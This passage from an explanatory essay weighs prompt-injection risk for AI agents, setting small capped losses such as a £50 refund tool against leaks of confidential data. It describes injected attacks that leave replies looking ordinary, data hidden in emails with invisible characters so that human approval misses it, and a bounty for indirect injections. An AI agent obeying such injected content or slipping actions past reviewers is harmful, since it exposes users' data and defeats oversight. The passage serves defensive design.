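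This position is strongest when each success costs little and the losses simply add up. Suppose the lamp shop's refund tool can pay at most £50 without a member of staff, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Ten thousand attempts would cost about £500:

10,000 × 0.001 × £50 = £500

A breach is nearly certain under the formula for repeated attempts, but the shop can afford one. It would probably also notice the 10,000 attempts in its logs long before the last one. A redesign that turns away real customers would not be worth paying for.

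By contrast, when one successful attack exposes every customer's address, the first breach does nearly all the damage. Cutting the success rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent then only makes a persistent attacker wait about ten times as long. The £50 limit is also a restriction in code, and without it the shop could not have capped the cost of each success.

In most scenarios in the 2026 competition, a successful attack left the user with an ordinary-looking reply, so a company that reviews only its agent's replies could miss harmful actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that human approval can also fail, even when the person reads the full email, because an attacker can hide data in it using characters that don't appear on the screen.

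A low rate of successful attacks is acceptable for a bot whose powers are small, capped and reversible, but not for one that can reach data the company could never get back once leaked. The hard cases are general office assistants such as Copilot, which are useful because they read everything and can take many kinds of action. A company could split such an assistant into narrower ones, or let it read outsiders' mail only in sessions with no access to confidential files, but either change would make the assistant less useful.

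Better evidence on these assistants may come from tests of complete products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a three-week public bounty for indirect injections against agents running in the software that companies use to deploy them. The results should show whether the surrounding safeguards stop most attacks that fool the model.
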